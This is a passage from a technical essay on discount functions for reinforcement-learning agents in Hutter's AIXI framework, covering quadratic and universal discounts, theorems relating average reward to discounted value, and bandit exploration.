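The sum collapses as before, so Γ_k = 1/(k+k0) and the half-horizon is k+k0 steps. The first ten steps carry 10/(11+k0) of the weight. With k0 = 14 this is 40 per cent, the same as for the geometric discount with γ = 0.95, and the agent that can postpone its reward also switches at step 5, as it does with that discount. With k0 = 99 it switches at step 11 and receives 10/11 for ever. An agent choosing between ten quick rewards and a lasting one waits for the lasting one from the start if k0 is 10 or more.

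But k0 is a number of steps that someone has to choose, and the main attraction of the quadratic discount was that it avoided such a choice. Choosing k0 matters less than choosing γ, because the effect of k0 shrinks with age. With k0 = 100, the half-horizon is 101 steps instead of 1 at step 1, and 1,100 instead of 1,000 at age 1,000. At age 100,000, the difference is a tenth of a per cent.

The unshifted discount also contains a time-scale, the length of one step. The slow and fast robots have the same horizon after an hour, but not in their first moments. The slow robot takes ten steps in its first second, and these carry 10/11 of the total discount weight. The fast robot takes a thousand, which carry 1000/1001. Speeding up the controller therefore makes the robot more impatient in real time at the start of its life.

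Any choice of weights must include a time-scale, such as the length of a step or a constant like k0. Without one, the tail weight at elapsed time t would have to be proportional to a negative power of t, such as 1/t, which is infinite at t = 0.

The starting point also matters for an agent with a past, and the proposal leaves open which event counts as the agent's birth. Suppose a system spends a million steps in a simulator and then moves into a real robot. Its half-horizon on the first real step is a million steps if the count began with the simulation but one step if the count begins with the move, although the system has learned the same things in both cases. Resetting the count in mid-life also makes the agent's plans inconsistent. Suppose the reset comes at step 1,001. Before it, step 1,011 has 98 per cent of the weight of step 1,001, so the agent plans to give up a reward of 0.9 at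 step 1,001 for a reward of 1 at step 1,011. After the reset these are steps 1 and 11, the later step has only 1/66 of the weight of the earlier one, and the agent prefers 0.02 now to 1 ten steps later.

With the shift, the horizon still grows in proportion to age in the long run, and plans stay consistent as long as nobody resets the step count. But the designer can no longer avoid choosing a time-scale. Anyone who cares about the first few hundred steps must decide how far ahead a new agent should look, and one step is a poor default.

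### Do people become more far-sighted with age?

Hutter adds that people aged k years usually don't seem to plan their lives for more than perhaps the next k years. Lattimore and Hutter write that humans generally become less myopic as they grow older, and give this as a reason to allow discount functions with growing horizons.

Psychologists study the question through delay discounting, the fall in a reward's present value as the wait for it grows. They typically ask people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, and vary the sums until people have no preference. In *Discounting of Delayed Rewards*, an early comparison of three age groups, children discounted most steeply and older adults least, which fits the claim. But in *Value-Based Decision-Making and Its Relation to Cognition and Processing Noise* (2024), older adults discounted more steeply than young ones, even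 after the researchers controlled for decision consistency and spatial working memory.

The newest meta-analysis of the subject, *Age Effects on Delay Discounting across the Lifespan* (2023), pooled 178 effect sizes from 105 articles, with ages from 6.7 to 83.1 years. Discounting fell with age, but the pooled linear correlation was only about -0.06, so a linear trend in age accounts for well under one per cent of the variation between people. The relationship was also U-shaped, with discounting lowest at around age 50, depending on the size of the reward, and higher again in later life. On this evidence, people become more far-sighted only until middle age. The U was steeper for people with shorter life expectancies, which suggests that remaining time matters as well as age.

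If a person's weights fell with the inverse square of age in years, their patience would increase substantially throughout life. They would value $2,500 due in ten years at about $1,110 today at age 20 and about $1,840 at age 60. In *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards*, Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2026) gave 596 people aged 20 to 80 choices of this kind, with hypothetical rewards of up to $30,000 and delays of up to ten years. Older participants were more patient, but the correlation between age and patience was only 0.13. Among those aged 35 and over, patience increased with age only in the lower- and middle-income groups. Wan and colleagues criticize the earlier meta-analyses for leaving out income, and this difference between income groups may explain some of the inconsistent findings.

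People of the same age differ widely, so the average can change considerably with age even if the correlation is weak. But neither the reversal after 50 nor the lack of a trend among high earners fits a horizon proportional to age. Hutter's version is easier to defend because it sets only an upper limit on planning, and few 80-year-olds plan 80 years ahead. Either way, the comparison is a poor guide to what an artificial agent should do, because people face a death that gets closer every year and the agent in the model doesn't.

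### When average reward and discounted value agree

U_m is the average reward over the first m steps, (r_1 + … + r_m)/m, whereas V_k depends on rewards from step k onward. Assuming that the discount weights never increase, Hutter compares the two for essentially arbitrary reward sequences, including those whose average does not converge. The result depends on the ratio kγ_k/Γ_k, which is the agent's age divided by its quasi-horizon.

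- Theorem 15: if this ratio stays below some fixed bound, so that the horizon grows linearly with age or faster, and U_m converges to a limit α, then V_k converges to α too.
- Theorem 17: if the inverse ratio Γ_k/(kγ_k) stays below some fixed bound, so that the horizon grows linearly or slower, and V_k converges to α, then U_m converges to α too.
- Theorem 19: if both limits exist, they are equal, however the horizon behaves.

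| Discount | Age divided by quasi-horizon | If the average converges, must the value? | If the value converges, must the average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ^k | (1-γ)k, tends to infinity | no | yes |
| Sub-geometric, e^(-√k)/√k | ≈ √k/2, tends to infinity | no | yes |
| Quadratic, 1/(k(k+1)) | k/(k+1), tends to 1 | yes | yes |
| Power, k^(-α) | tends to α-1 | yes | yes |
| Near the edge, 1/(k ln²k) | ≈ 1/ln k, tends to 0 | yes | no |

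The sub-geometric discount has a growing horizon but still fails in the third column, because its horizon grows only with the square root of age. The power discounts, including the quadratic, lie on the boundary, where the long-run average exists exactly when the discounted value converges. This equivalence is Hutter's mathematical argument for them. Unlike the time-scale argument, it still holds when the start is shifted, because k/(k+k0+1) also tends to 1.

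### Alternating rewards and runs of growing length

The rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … have a long-run average of 1/2. Under a geometric discount, an agent about to receive a 1 has the value

(1-γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 1/(1+γ)

and an agent about to receive a 0 has γ times as much, γ/(1+γ). With γ = 0.95 the value alternates between 0.513 and 0.487 for ever and has no limit. The quadratic value starts at ln 2, or 0.693, but its distance from 1/2 shrinks to about 1/(4k), because a single reward makes up less and less of the remaining weight.

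The swing grows from 0.026 to almost 1, the largest possible, when the rewards come in longer and longer runs: one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average reward still converges to 1/2, since each run is a vanishing fraction of the steps before it. But the runs eventually become longer than any fixed horizon. The geometric agent's value is almost exactly 1 at the start of the run of 1,001 ones and almost exactly 0 at the start of the next run. The quadratic value converges to 1/2 because the runs near step k are only about √(2k) steps long, so the half-horizon of k steps covers many of them.

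Now take again the runs that double in length, one 1, two 0s, four 1s and so on, whose average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 for ever. Every run starts at a power of 2, and under the quadratic discount the run from step 2^n to step 2^(n+1)-1 carries exactly half of the remaining weight. The next run carries a quarter, the one after that an eighth. At the start of a run of ones the value is therefore

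1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3

and at the start of a run of zeros it is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. The average and the quadratic value swing between the same two numbers, but in opposite phase. Just before a run of ones the average has dropped to about 1/3, and the value has risen to 2/3.

Under the discount 1/(k ln²k), the value does converge. The tail weight at step 2^n is about 1/(n ln 2), so the run that starts there carries only about 1/(n+1) of the remaining weight. Each run now plays the role that a single reward played when the quadratic agent received 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and the value tends to 1/2 with an error of about 1/(4n). Convergence is slow because n is the logarithm of age. To get within 0.01 of the limit, the agent has to reach step 2^25, or about 34 million. Its average reward never stops swinging between 1/3 and 2/3.

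### Slicing the weights into running averages

The proof of Theorem 15 expresses the discounted value at step k entirely in terms of running averages. Picture the weights γ_k, γ_(k+1), … as a row of columns that never get taller from left to right. The drop from column j to the next is δ_j = γ_j - γ_(j+1), which is never negative, and the height of column i is the sum of all the drops from i onward. We can therefore rebuild the columns out of horizontal slices, where slice j has thickness δ_j and stretches from step k to step j. All rewards in a slice have the same weight, so slice j contributes δ_j times the plain sum r_k + … + r_j. That sum equals the total of the first j rewards minus the total of the first k-1, which gives

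V_k = (1/Γ_k) · Σ_(j≥k) δ_j · [j·U_j - (k-1)·U_(k-1)]

Suppose that from some step on, every running average lies within a small distance d of α. The value is furthest above α if all the averages U_j from step k onward equal α+d while U_(k-1) equals α-d. The thicknesses δ_j add up to γ_k, and the products j·δ_j add up to (k-1)γ_k + Γ_k. Putting these into the formula shows that V_k exceeds α by at most

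(1 + 2(k-1)γ_k/Γ_k) · d

The same bound holds below α. For the quadratic discount, the factor in front of d is 1 + 2(k-1)/(k+1), which is always less than 3, so once the running averages stay within 0.001 of α, the value stays within 0.003. For the geometric discount with γ = 0.95, the factor is 1 + 0.1(k-1), which is 101 at age 1,001 and keeps growing, so the bound becomes useless. At that age, the next 14 steps can move the running average by little more than 1 per cent, whatever their rewards, so the average gives almost no information about those steps, which carry half of the geometric agent's remaining weight.

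For Theorem 17, Hutter does the reverse, building an average out of discounted values. He wants equal weight on every reward from step k to step m. V_k gives too little weight to the later ones, so he adds multiples of V_(k+1), V_(k+2) and so on up to V_m to even out the weights. These values also include rewards after step m, which leaves a surplus equal to V_(m+1) times Γ_(m+1)/(γ_m(m-k+1)). For an average over the second half of the agent's life, where k is about m/2, this factor stays bounded if the quasi-horizon grows at most in proportion to age. It is at most 2 for the quadratic discount, but grows as about 2 ln m for 1/(k ln²k). If the average over the second half of life converges as m grows, so does the average over the whole life, because the first half can be split in the same way repeatedly.

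Theorem 19 needs no condition on the horizon because one of two arguments always works. If the quasi-horizon grows at most linearly, Theorem 17 applies directly. If not, there are infinitely many ages at which the quasi-horizon is larger than the agent's age. At those ages the factor in front of d is less than 3, so the value must approach the average's limit α. Since the value has a limit by assumption, that limit must be α. This covers even discounts whose horizon keeps alternating between very short and very long relative to the agent's age.

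### Why the conditions cannot be weaker

Hutter shows that each horizon condition is necessary as well as sufficient. For every non-increasing discount that violates the condition of Theorem 15, his Proposition 16 gives a reward sequence whose average converges while its discounted value does not. The rewards come in rare bursts, each just long enough to carry half of the remaining discount weight. For γ = 0.95, that takes 14 steps. For example, a sequence can have 14 ones just before each power of ten from 100 onward, and zeros everywhere else. The first 10^n steps contain fewer than 14n ones, so the average tends to 0. Yet the discounted value is at least 0.51 at the start of every burst and practically 0 right after it.

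Proposition 18 does the same for discounts that violate the condition of Theorem 17. Here a burst can last as long as the agent has already lived and still carry little weight. For the discount 1/(k ln²k), suppose each burst runs from step k to step 2k-1, and the bursts start near steps e^4, e^9, e^16 and so on. The first three start at steps 55, 8,103 and about 8.9 million. The burst at step 8,103 carries about 7 per cent of the remaining weight, and the next carries about 4 per cent. These shares shrink fast enough that the value tends to 0. But the average is at least 1/2 at the end of each burst and falls below 0.01 before the next one starts, so it does not converge.

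The theorems also fail if the weights may increase. For example, if odd steps have weight 0, even steps have positive weight, and the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, …, then every reward of 1 has weight 0. The value is therefore always 0, although the average reward is 1/2.

Even with smooth weights, the discounted value can converge to something other than the average reward. In Hutter's example, γ_k = [2 + cos(π√(2k))]/k², neighbouring weights become almost equal while the waves get longer. The wave lengths match the runs in a reward sequence of one 1, two 0s, three 1s and so on, so the troughs fall on the ones and the crests on the zeros. The average reward is 1/2, but Hutter gives the limit of the value as 1/2 - 1/π, or 0.18, which would be right if the 2 in the formula were a 1. With the formula as written, the bracket averages 2 - 2/π over the ones and 2 + 2/π over the zeros, so the limit is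 1/2 - 1/(2π), or 0.34. Either way, it is below the average. The universal discount 2^(-K(k)) falls outside all three theorems because its weights also jump up and down, in this case with the complexity of k.

### Equal limits, different choices

The theorems compare two ways of scoring the same sequence of rewards. They don't imply that an agent that maximizes its quadratic value also maximizes its average reward. Given a choice between ten quick rewards and a lasting one, the newborn quadratic agent takes the quick rewards, because at step 1 the first ten steps carry nearly all the weight. Its average reward and its value then both tend to 0, as Theorem 19 requires. If it had waited, both would have tended to 1.

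This gap remains as the agent ages. At age k, the quadratic agent turns down a permanent reward of 1 per step that starts more than k steps away if it can instead have a reward of 1 on each step of the wait. At age 1,000, for example, it would wait 900 steps but not 1,100. An agent that maximized long-run average reward would accept any finite wait.

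## The edge of summability and Hutter's universal discount

### How slowly the weights can fall

The quadratic discount gives an agent a half-horizon equal to its age. Weights that fall more slowly give a longer half-horizon, and the only limit is that their sum must be finite. With a power discount k^(-α), the horizon lengthens as α approaches 1, but at α = 1 the weights 1/k have an infinite sum, so the agent no longer has a value to maximize.

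Many discounts lie between 1/k and the power discounts. The weights 1/(k ln²k) have a finite sum and a half-horizon of about k² steps. The weights 1/(k ln k) have an infinite sum, but the first 10^100 of them add up to only about 6.2. Dividing these weights by (ln ln k)² makes the sum finite again. The tail weight is then about 1/ln ln k, which halves when ln k is squared, so the half-horizon is about k^(ln k) steps. At age 1,000 that is 5 × 10^20 steps. The same construction continues with ln ln ln k, and then with a fourth logarithm.

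Weights that never increase and have a finite sum must eventually stay below 1/k. Each step from k/2 to k has weight at least γ_k, so k·γ_k is at most 2Γ_(k/2), which tends to zero. Weights that sometimes increase can exceed 1/k at infinitely many steps and still have a finite sum, as Hutter's universal discount does.

### No summable discount falls slowest

Take any summable discount whose weights are all positive, and divide each weight γ_k by √Γ_k. Because Γ_k tends to zero, the new weights exceed the old ones by a factor that grows without limit. Their sum is still finite. To see this, write γ_k as a difference of two tail weights and factor it:

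γ_k = Γ_k - Γ_(k+1) = (√Γ_k - √Γ_(k+1)) · (√Γ_k + √Γ_(k+1))

The last bracket is at most 2√Γ_k, so

γ_k/√Γ_k ≤ 2(√Γ_k - √Γ_(k+1))

From step k onward, the right-hand side sums to 2√Γ_k, so the new tail weight is at most 2√Γ_k. It is also at least √Γ_k, because each of its terms is divided by √Γ_k or less. The new horizon for any ε is therefore at least as long as the old horizon for 4ε². For example, the new horizon for ε = 0.05 is at least as long as the old one for ε = 0.01.

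| Discount | After division by √Γ_k, up to a constant factor | Half-horizon before | Half-horizon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | geometric, γ ≈ 0.975 | 14 steps | 28 steps |
| Quadratic | ≈ k^(-1.5) | k | ≈ 3k |
| Near the edge, 1/(k ln²k) | ≈ 1/(k ln^1.5 k) | ≈ k² | ≈ k⁴ |

Repeating the division on the quadratic discount gives half-horizons of about 3k, 15k, 255k and so on. No discount has the longest horizon, so a designer who wants the agent to look as far ahead as possible can choose a best discount only if we restrict which discounts are allowed.

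### Weights from Kolmogorov complexity

Hutter's universal discount sets

γ_k = 2^(-K(k))

where K is prefix Kolmogorov complexity, which also sets AIXI's prior weights. By the Kraft inequality, the discount weights sum to at most 1. Steps with a short description get a large weight, and steps whose number has no pattern get a small one.

The universal discount is at least as large as every computable summable discount, up to a constant factor. This follows from a property of K that *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* states in general form. We can scale any computable summable discount so that its total is at most 1, then round each weight down to a power of two, 2^(-f(k)). The lengths f(k) then satisfy the Kraft inequality, so a program can assign each k a code word of f(k) bits, with no code word being the beginning of another. A decoder followed by the code word for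 k is a program that prints k. If the decoder has 200 bits, K(k) is at most f(k) + 200, and the universal weight is at least 2^(-201) times the scaled weight at every step.

That factor is tiny, but it doesn't depend on k. If a program can also compute a discount's tail weight Γ_k, then dividing the discount by √Γ_k gives another computable summable discount. The universal discount is also at least a positive constant times this one. Since Γ_k tends to 0, the ratio of the universal weight to the original weight tends to infinity.

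The universal discount falls slowest, up to a constant factor, only among discounts that a program can approximate from below. A program can approximate 2^(-K(k)) from below by running all programs in parallel and raising its estimate whenever it finds a shorter one that prints k. Any weights that a program can approximate from below, and that have a finite sum, are at most a constant times 2^(-K(k)). The division works on the universal discount too and yields weights that fall more slowly, but these eventually exceed every constant multiple of 2^(-K(k)), so no program can approximate them from below.

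### A horizon beyond every computable bound

Let g be any computable function, for example g(k) = 2^k. The half-horizon of the universal discount exceeds g(k) at infinitely many ages k.

If it didn't, then from some age k_0 on the half-horizon would be at most g(k), so moving from step k to step k+g(k) would at least halve the tail weight. Repeating this move from k_0 gives the steps k_1 = k_0 + g(k_0), k_2 = k_1 + g(k_1) and so on. After j moves the tail weight is at most 2^(-j).

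But a program can print k_j from the number j and a fixed set of instructions for g and the starting point, so K(k_j) is at most K(j) plus a constant. Since K(j) is at most 2 log₂ j plus a constant, step k_j has a weight of at least c/j² for some constant c > 0. The tail weight at k_j includes this step, so it is also at least c/j². For large j, c/j² is larger than 2^(-j), which is a contradiction. If c is 2^(-100), the contradiction appears at j = 114.

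Starting from step 1 with g(k) = 2^k, the moves lead to steps 3, 11 and 2,059, and then to a step whose number has 620 digits. Even along this sequence, the remaining weight shrinks no faster than 1/j².

This proof doesn't rule out that the half-horizon keeps falling back below g(k) at other ages. Ruling that out takes a theorem about Gregory Chaitin's halting probability Ω, the probability that a program made of random bits halts. Suppose that a single step k carried at least a fixed share of the remaining weight Γ_k. Run all programs for k steps and add up the weights of those that have halted. The programs that halt later weigh at most a constant times Γ_k, because each one describes its own running time, which is a number greater than k. Knowing k would therefore give Ω with an error of about 2^(-K(k)), so K(k) bits would suffice for roughly the first K(k) binary digits of Ω. Chaitin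 proved that describing the first n digits takes n bits plus a surplus that tends to infinity, so a single step can carry such a share at only finitely many k. The same argument applies to the stretch from k to k+g(k), if we number such stretches and treat each as a single step. So for every computable g, the half-horizon exceeds g(k) from some age on, and the horizon tends to infinity for every ε.

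### What Hutter claims for it

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter concedes that a horizon proportional to age might serve every practical need, but he is uncomfortable in theory with limiting the horizon from the start. He recommends the universal discount because it has the largest horizon among those with a "guaranteed finite and enumerable reward sum", where "enumerable" means that a program can approximate the sum from below. This condition is essential because dividing a discount by √Γ_k always produces another with a longer horizon for small ε.

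Hutter also compares the universal discount to k^(-1-ε) with a small ε, since 2^(-K(k)) is at most 1/k for most k and at least c/(k log²k) for all k. The upper bound follows from summability. If W is the total weight of the 2^n steps from 2^n to 2^(n+1)-1, then fewer than 2^(n+1) · W of them can weigh more than 1/k, which is a share of less than 2W. This share tends to zero because the weights are summable and W therefore tends to zero. The comparison fits most of the individual weights, but the horizon of k^(-1-ε) grows only in proportion to age.

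Hutter's other reason is that the universal discount can "mimic" more short-sighted ones. In his formulation, the discount caps the reward at step k at 2^(-K(k)), and the agent adds up the rewards it gets. A designer who prefers the quadratic discount can keep the reward at step k between 0 and c/(k(k+1)), which respects the cap if c is small enough. The agent then behaves exactly as if it had a quadratic discount. No other discount that a program can approximate from below allows larger rewards, except by a constant factor. But the designer has to know a safe value of c, which depends on the length of a decoder on the chosen machine.

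Hutter's course slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, based on his 2005 book of the same name, make stronger statements with fewer conditions. According to the slides, the universal discount has the "largest possible horizon", its tail weight decreases more slowly than any computable function, and its half-horizon increases faster than any computable function. The statements about the tail weight and the half-horizon are correct from some age on. The statement about the largest possible horizon holds only among discounts that a program can approximate from below.

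Another slide wrongly lists 2^(-K(k)) as a discount for which γ_(k+1)/γ_k tends to 1 and the horizon is of the order of the agent's age. K(k) is a whole number, so the ratio is always a power of 2 and could tend to 1 only if K(k) were constant from some point on. That is impossible because only finitely many numbers have programs of any given length. The horizon grows much faster than age, according to the slides' own table. The slides' theorem on learning in recoverable environments uses the ratio condition, so as stated it does not cover the universal discount.

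### Jagged weights

Suppose that on the chosen machine, the shortest program that prints 2^100 has 40 bits. Step 2^100 then has weight 2^(-40). Fewer than one in 500 of the 2^99 steps just before it have a program shorter than 90 bits, so nearly all of these steps have weight 2^(-90) or less. The agent would give up a reward of 1 at almost any of them for a reward of 10^(-14) at step 2^100. The steps right next to 2^100 also have large weights, because a program needs only a few more bits to add or subtract 1.

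This preference is so strong that step 2^n carries at least a fixed share of the total weight of the 2^n steps from 2^n to 2^(n+1)-1, however large n is. This again follows from the dominance property. Given n, a program can approximate the total weight of this block from below, and these totals sum to at most 1, so each total is at most a constant times 2^(-K(n)). The shortest program that prints 2^n is at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest one that prints n, so step 2^n alone weighs at least a smaller positive constant times 2^(-K(n)).

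The agent's plans stay consistent because the weights still belong to absolute time steps. But the plans favour steps whose numbers happen to be easy to describe, even though nothing about the agent's task makes those steps more important. If the designer starts the count 1,000 steps earlier, the favoured moments all shift by 1,000 steps. Because the weights sometimes increase, they cannot be read as survival probabilities, and Hutter's theorems on average reward do not apply to them.

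A running minimum, which gives step k the smallest universal weight of any step up to k, fixes much of this. The new weights never increase, and their sum is finite because none exceeds the old weight. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so at least one of the first 2^m steps has complexity m or more, and the new weight is at most 2^(-m) from step 2^m onward. It is therefore below 2/k at every step k. At step 2^100 it is at most 2^(-100), so the spike there disappears.

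Taking the running minimum of the weights preserves the long horizon. Any number with n binary digits can be computed by a program made of a shortest program for n, the n digits and some fixed instructions, so its complexity is at most n + K(n) plus a constant. The same bound, with a larger constant, holds for all smaller numbers. The new weight of each of the 2^(n-1) steps with n digits is therefore at least a constant times 2^(-n-K(n)), and their total weight is at least a constant times 2^(-K(n)). This matches the upper bound for the original weights, so each block of steps with n digits keeps at least a fixed share of its weight. The argument with the steps k_0, k_1, k_2, ... works as before, and the half-horizon still exceeds every computable bound infinitely often.

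For every computable summable discount, there is a constant such that the weight at each step k is at most that constant times 2^(-K(k)). If the discount also never increases, its weight at step k is at most its weight at any earlier step, so it is at most the same constant times the running minimum of 2^(-K(k)).

With monotone weights, we can apply Hutter's theorems on average reward. K(n) and K(n+1) differ by at most a constant, so neighbouring blocks have comparable weight and the ratio of the agent's age to its quasi-horizon is bounded. Therefore, if the average reward converges, the discounted value converges to the same limit. The converse fails, as it does for 1/(k ln²k), because no constant multiple of age bounds the quasi-horizon. If one did, the half-horizon would also grow at most in proportion to age, but no computable function bounds it.

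The quasi-horizon Γ_k/γ_k is still at most a constant times k log²k, because the running minimum is at least c/(k log²k) and its total is at most 1. If we read these weights as survival probabilities, the agent's expected remaining life has a computable bound, but half of that expectation comes from times beyond any computable horizon.

The running minimum still changes only by powers of 2, so the ratio of neighbouring weights doesn't tend to 1. However, the present reward's share of the tail weight tends to zero, because that reward's weight is below 2/k and the tail weight is at least of order 1/log k.

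### An incomputable discount that depends on a machine

K(k) is incomputable, so the universal discount and its running minimum are too. This isn't a decisive objection for an agent that is itself incomputable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) assumes only that a program can approximate the discount from below, which is possible for both discounts. But Lattimore and Hutter point out that many of their theorems on asymptotic optimality apply only to computable discounts.

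An agent that had to estimate the weights would raise its estimates as it found shorter programs. It would raise them sooner for some steps than for others, so the relative weight of two future steps would change as the agent aged. By Lattimore and Hutter's criterion for consistent plans, such an agent can make a plan and later abandon it, even if it has learned nothing new about its environment.

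The weights also depend on the universal machine. Changing the machine changes K(k) by at most a constant, but the constant can be large enough to control the agent's behaviour for a very long time. For example, given any universal machine, we can build another that prints 1,000,000 when its program is the single bit 0 and runs the old machine on the remaining bits when its program starts with 1. The new machine is still universal, but it gives step 1,000,000 weight 1/2 and halves the weight of every other step, so the other steps together weigh at most 1/2. Before step 1,000,000, the agent would never give up a reward of 1 at that step to get a reward of 1 at every other step.

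The distortion is gone after step 1,000,000, but we could have built any other step, or any finite list of steps, into the machine. Over an infinite life, the distortion is only loosely bounded. If the complexities on two machines never differ by more than 100 bits, the half-horizon on one is at most the horizon for ε = 2^(-201) on the other.

The choice of machine matters little in the long run for predicting sequences. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) recalls that when a Solomonoff predictor forecasts a deterministic computable binary sequence, it makes at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity in errors. The paper argues that AIXI has no such guarantee, because it explores too little to correct the bias of its prior. Using K for the discount as well makes what the agent values depend on the choice of machine, and evidence cannot correct that dependence.

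### Bounding the total reward instead

Lattimore and Hutter call the choice of a discount function a major philosophical challenge. As an alternative, they consider Legg and Hutter's 2007 suggestion to admit only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1 and let the agent maximize the undiscounted sum. This removes the need to choose a discount, and every reward counts the same whenever it arrives.

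The first drawback is that an optimal policy may not exist. The agent that can postpone a single reward of (k-1)/k never receives more than 1 in total, so its environment belongs to the class. Without a discount, the agent again has no best time to switch.

AIXI's prior has an effect similar to the universal discount. Some deterministic environments give their whole reward of 1 at step k, whatever the agent does. Every program for such an environment also describes k, so by the dominance property, these environments together have a weight of at most a constant times 2^(-K(k)). Before it has learned anything, AIXI therefore expects little reward from these environments when k is large and complex, even without a discount. Like the universal discount, these weights depend on the choice of universal machine.

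Lattimore and Hutter report that all their negative theorems still hold after this change, but their positive theorem does not. They say this is easy to see and give no proof. The positive theorem is that under geometric discounting, some incomputable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, meaning that the time-average of its gap to the optimal value tends to zero. One way to see the result is to take an environment from the discounted setting and multiply its reward at step k by the weight 1/(k(k+1)). The rewards then total at most 1, and the plain sum of future rewards ranks policies as the quadratic value did. The same construction works for any computable discount with a total of at most 1. An agent in the new setting must therefore handle all these discounts at once, including the quadratic one, for which no weakly asymptotically optimal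 policy exists.

This argument needs a value that measures rewards relative to what the agent can still get, as dividing by Γ_k did. For computable policies, the plain sum of rewards is enough. Given a program that computes the policy, an environment can give reward 1 the first time the agent deviates from the policy. An agent that follows the policy never receives any reward, though at every step it could get 1 by deviating.

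Under the plain sum, the test is almost trivial for incomputable policies. One such policy follows a fixed, endless sequence of actions, built by going through a list of all pairs of a deterministic computable environment and a fraction q. For each pair, if some continuation of the sequence would push the total reward in that environment above q, the construction adds that continuation. Otherwise it adds an arbitrary action. Let C be the total that this sequence ever collects in the true environment. For any q above C, no such continuation existed when that pair came up, so from then on no policy could have pushed the total above q. The reward still within reach therefore shrinks to zero, and so does the gap to the optimum. This makes the policy strongly asymptotically optimal under the plain sum, meaning that the gap itself tends to zero and not just its average, although the policy ignores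 everything it observes and may walk into every trap.

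## Where a lengthening horizon helps: bandits and recoverable environments

### Paying to learn about an unknown arm

An agent that doesn't know its environment sometimes has to give up reward in order to learn, and its horizon determines how much it is willing to give up. The simplest setting for this is the multi-armed bandit, named after a slot machine with several levers, or arms. At each step, the agent pulls one arm and receives a reward drawn from that arm's distribution, which it may not know. Pulls have no lasting effect on the machine, so the agent can return to any arm later.

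A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior belief about the arms, updates it by Bayes' rule after every pull, and follows the plan with the highest expected discounted reward. When choosing the plan, the agent accounts for what it might learn from a pull and how it would then act.

In a made-up example that can be solved by hand, one arm always gives a reward of 1/2, and the agent knows this. The agent doesn't know the other arm's reward. With probability p it is 1 on every pull, and otherwise it is 0 on every pull, so a single pull reveals which.

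An agent that stays with the known arm forever has a value of 1/2. If it pulls the unknown arm at age k, it receives 1 at every step from then on with probability p. With probability 1-p it receives 0 now and goes back to the known arm. Its value is therefore

p + (1-p) · (Γ_(k+1)/Γ_k) · 1/2

Since Γ_(k+1)/Γ_k = 1 - γ_k/Γ_k, this exceeds 1/2 exactly when

p/(1-p) > γ_k/Γ_k

The right-hand side is the present reward's share of the remaining weight. For the geometric discount with γ = 0.95, it is 1/20 at every age. If p = 0.04, then p/(1-p) is 1/24, which is below this threshold, so the agent pulls the known arm. That pull teaches it nothing, so it faces the same comparison at the next step and never tries the other arm. If the other arm does pay 1, the agent earns half of what it could for the rest of its life. Raising γ to 0.999 lowers the threshold to 1/1000, but the threshold stays positive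 for every γ below 1.

Under the quadratic discount, the share is 1/(k+1), so pulling the unknown arm beats never pulling it once the age exceeds 23. The agent still doesn't pull at age 24, because waiting is better. If the arm is good, waiting one more step forfeits a gain of 1/2 at step k. If it is bad, waiting moves a loss of 1/2 from step k to step k+1, which has less weight. Pulling now is better than pulling at the next step when

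p/(1-p) > 1 - γ_(k+1)/γ_k = 2/(k+2)

With p = 0.04, waiting is better until age 46, when the agent is indifferent between pulling now and pulling one step later. After that, any further delay reduces the value it gets. For other values of p, the same calculation gives an age of 2/p - 4, rounded up, or step 1 if p is 0.4 or more.

| Probability p that the unknown arm is good | Geometric agent (γ = 0.95) pulls it at | Quadratic agent pulls it at |
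|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | step 1 | step 1 |
| 0.1 | step 1 | step 16 |
| 0.04 | never | step 46 |
| 0.001 | never | step 1,996 |

The quadratic agent is slower when the unknown arm is fairly promising, because it is impatient when young. But for every positive p, it pulls the arm at a finite age, as does an agent with any discount whose horizon grows without limit. Seen from step 1, the expected gain from pulling at step k rather than never is proportional to pΓ_k - (1-p)γ_k. For these discounts, γ_k/Γ_k tends to zero, so the gain is positive at some age. As with the postponed reward, the gain also shrinks to zero in the long run, so it peaks at a finite age, when the agent pulls the arm.

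### Giving up on the better arm

In less artificial bandits, a single pull doesn't reveal an arm's value, and bad luck can lead an agent to abandon a good arm. Suppose the known arm still gives a reward of 1/2, while the other gives 1 with unknown probability θ and 0 otherwise, and the agent has a uniform prior over θ. With γ = 0.95, a Bayes-optimal agent starts with the unknown arm. If the first two pulls both give 0, the probability that θ exceeds 1/2 falls from 1/2 to 1/8, and the agent switches permanently to the known arm because further exploration is no longer worth the lost reward. An arm with θ = 0.8 fails twice in a row one time in 25, so the agent has at least a 4 per cent chance of ending up with 0.5 per step when it could have averaged 0.8.

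Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, proved that when one arm is known and the discount is "regular", an optimal agent that pulls the known arm should keep pulling it forever. A discount is regular if the present reward's share of the remaining weight never falls with age. The geometric discount and a fixed lifetime are regular, but the quadratic discount is not. Under the quadratic discount, the agent in the first example pulls the known arm 45 times and then tries the unknown one.

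Under geometric discounting, pulling a known arm changes neither the agent's beliefs nor the relative weights of future steps, so an agent that pulls it once will pull it forever. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) makes the same point about any rule that depends only on the agent's current beliefs. With a growing horizon, the choice also depends on the agent's age, so the agent can switch arms without new evidence.

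The geometric discount is popular in this field because it makes the problem much easier to solve. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) recounts that Gittins showed in 1979 that the optimal agent can compute one number for each arm and pull the arm with the highest. This number, the Gittins index, is the steady reward a known arm would have to give for the agent to be indifferent between the two arms. In the one-pull example it is p/(p + (1-p)(1-γ)), or about 0.45 for p = 0.04, so the agent prefers a certain 0.5. According to *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011), optimal strategies for general discounts are less tractable.

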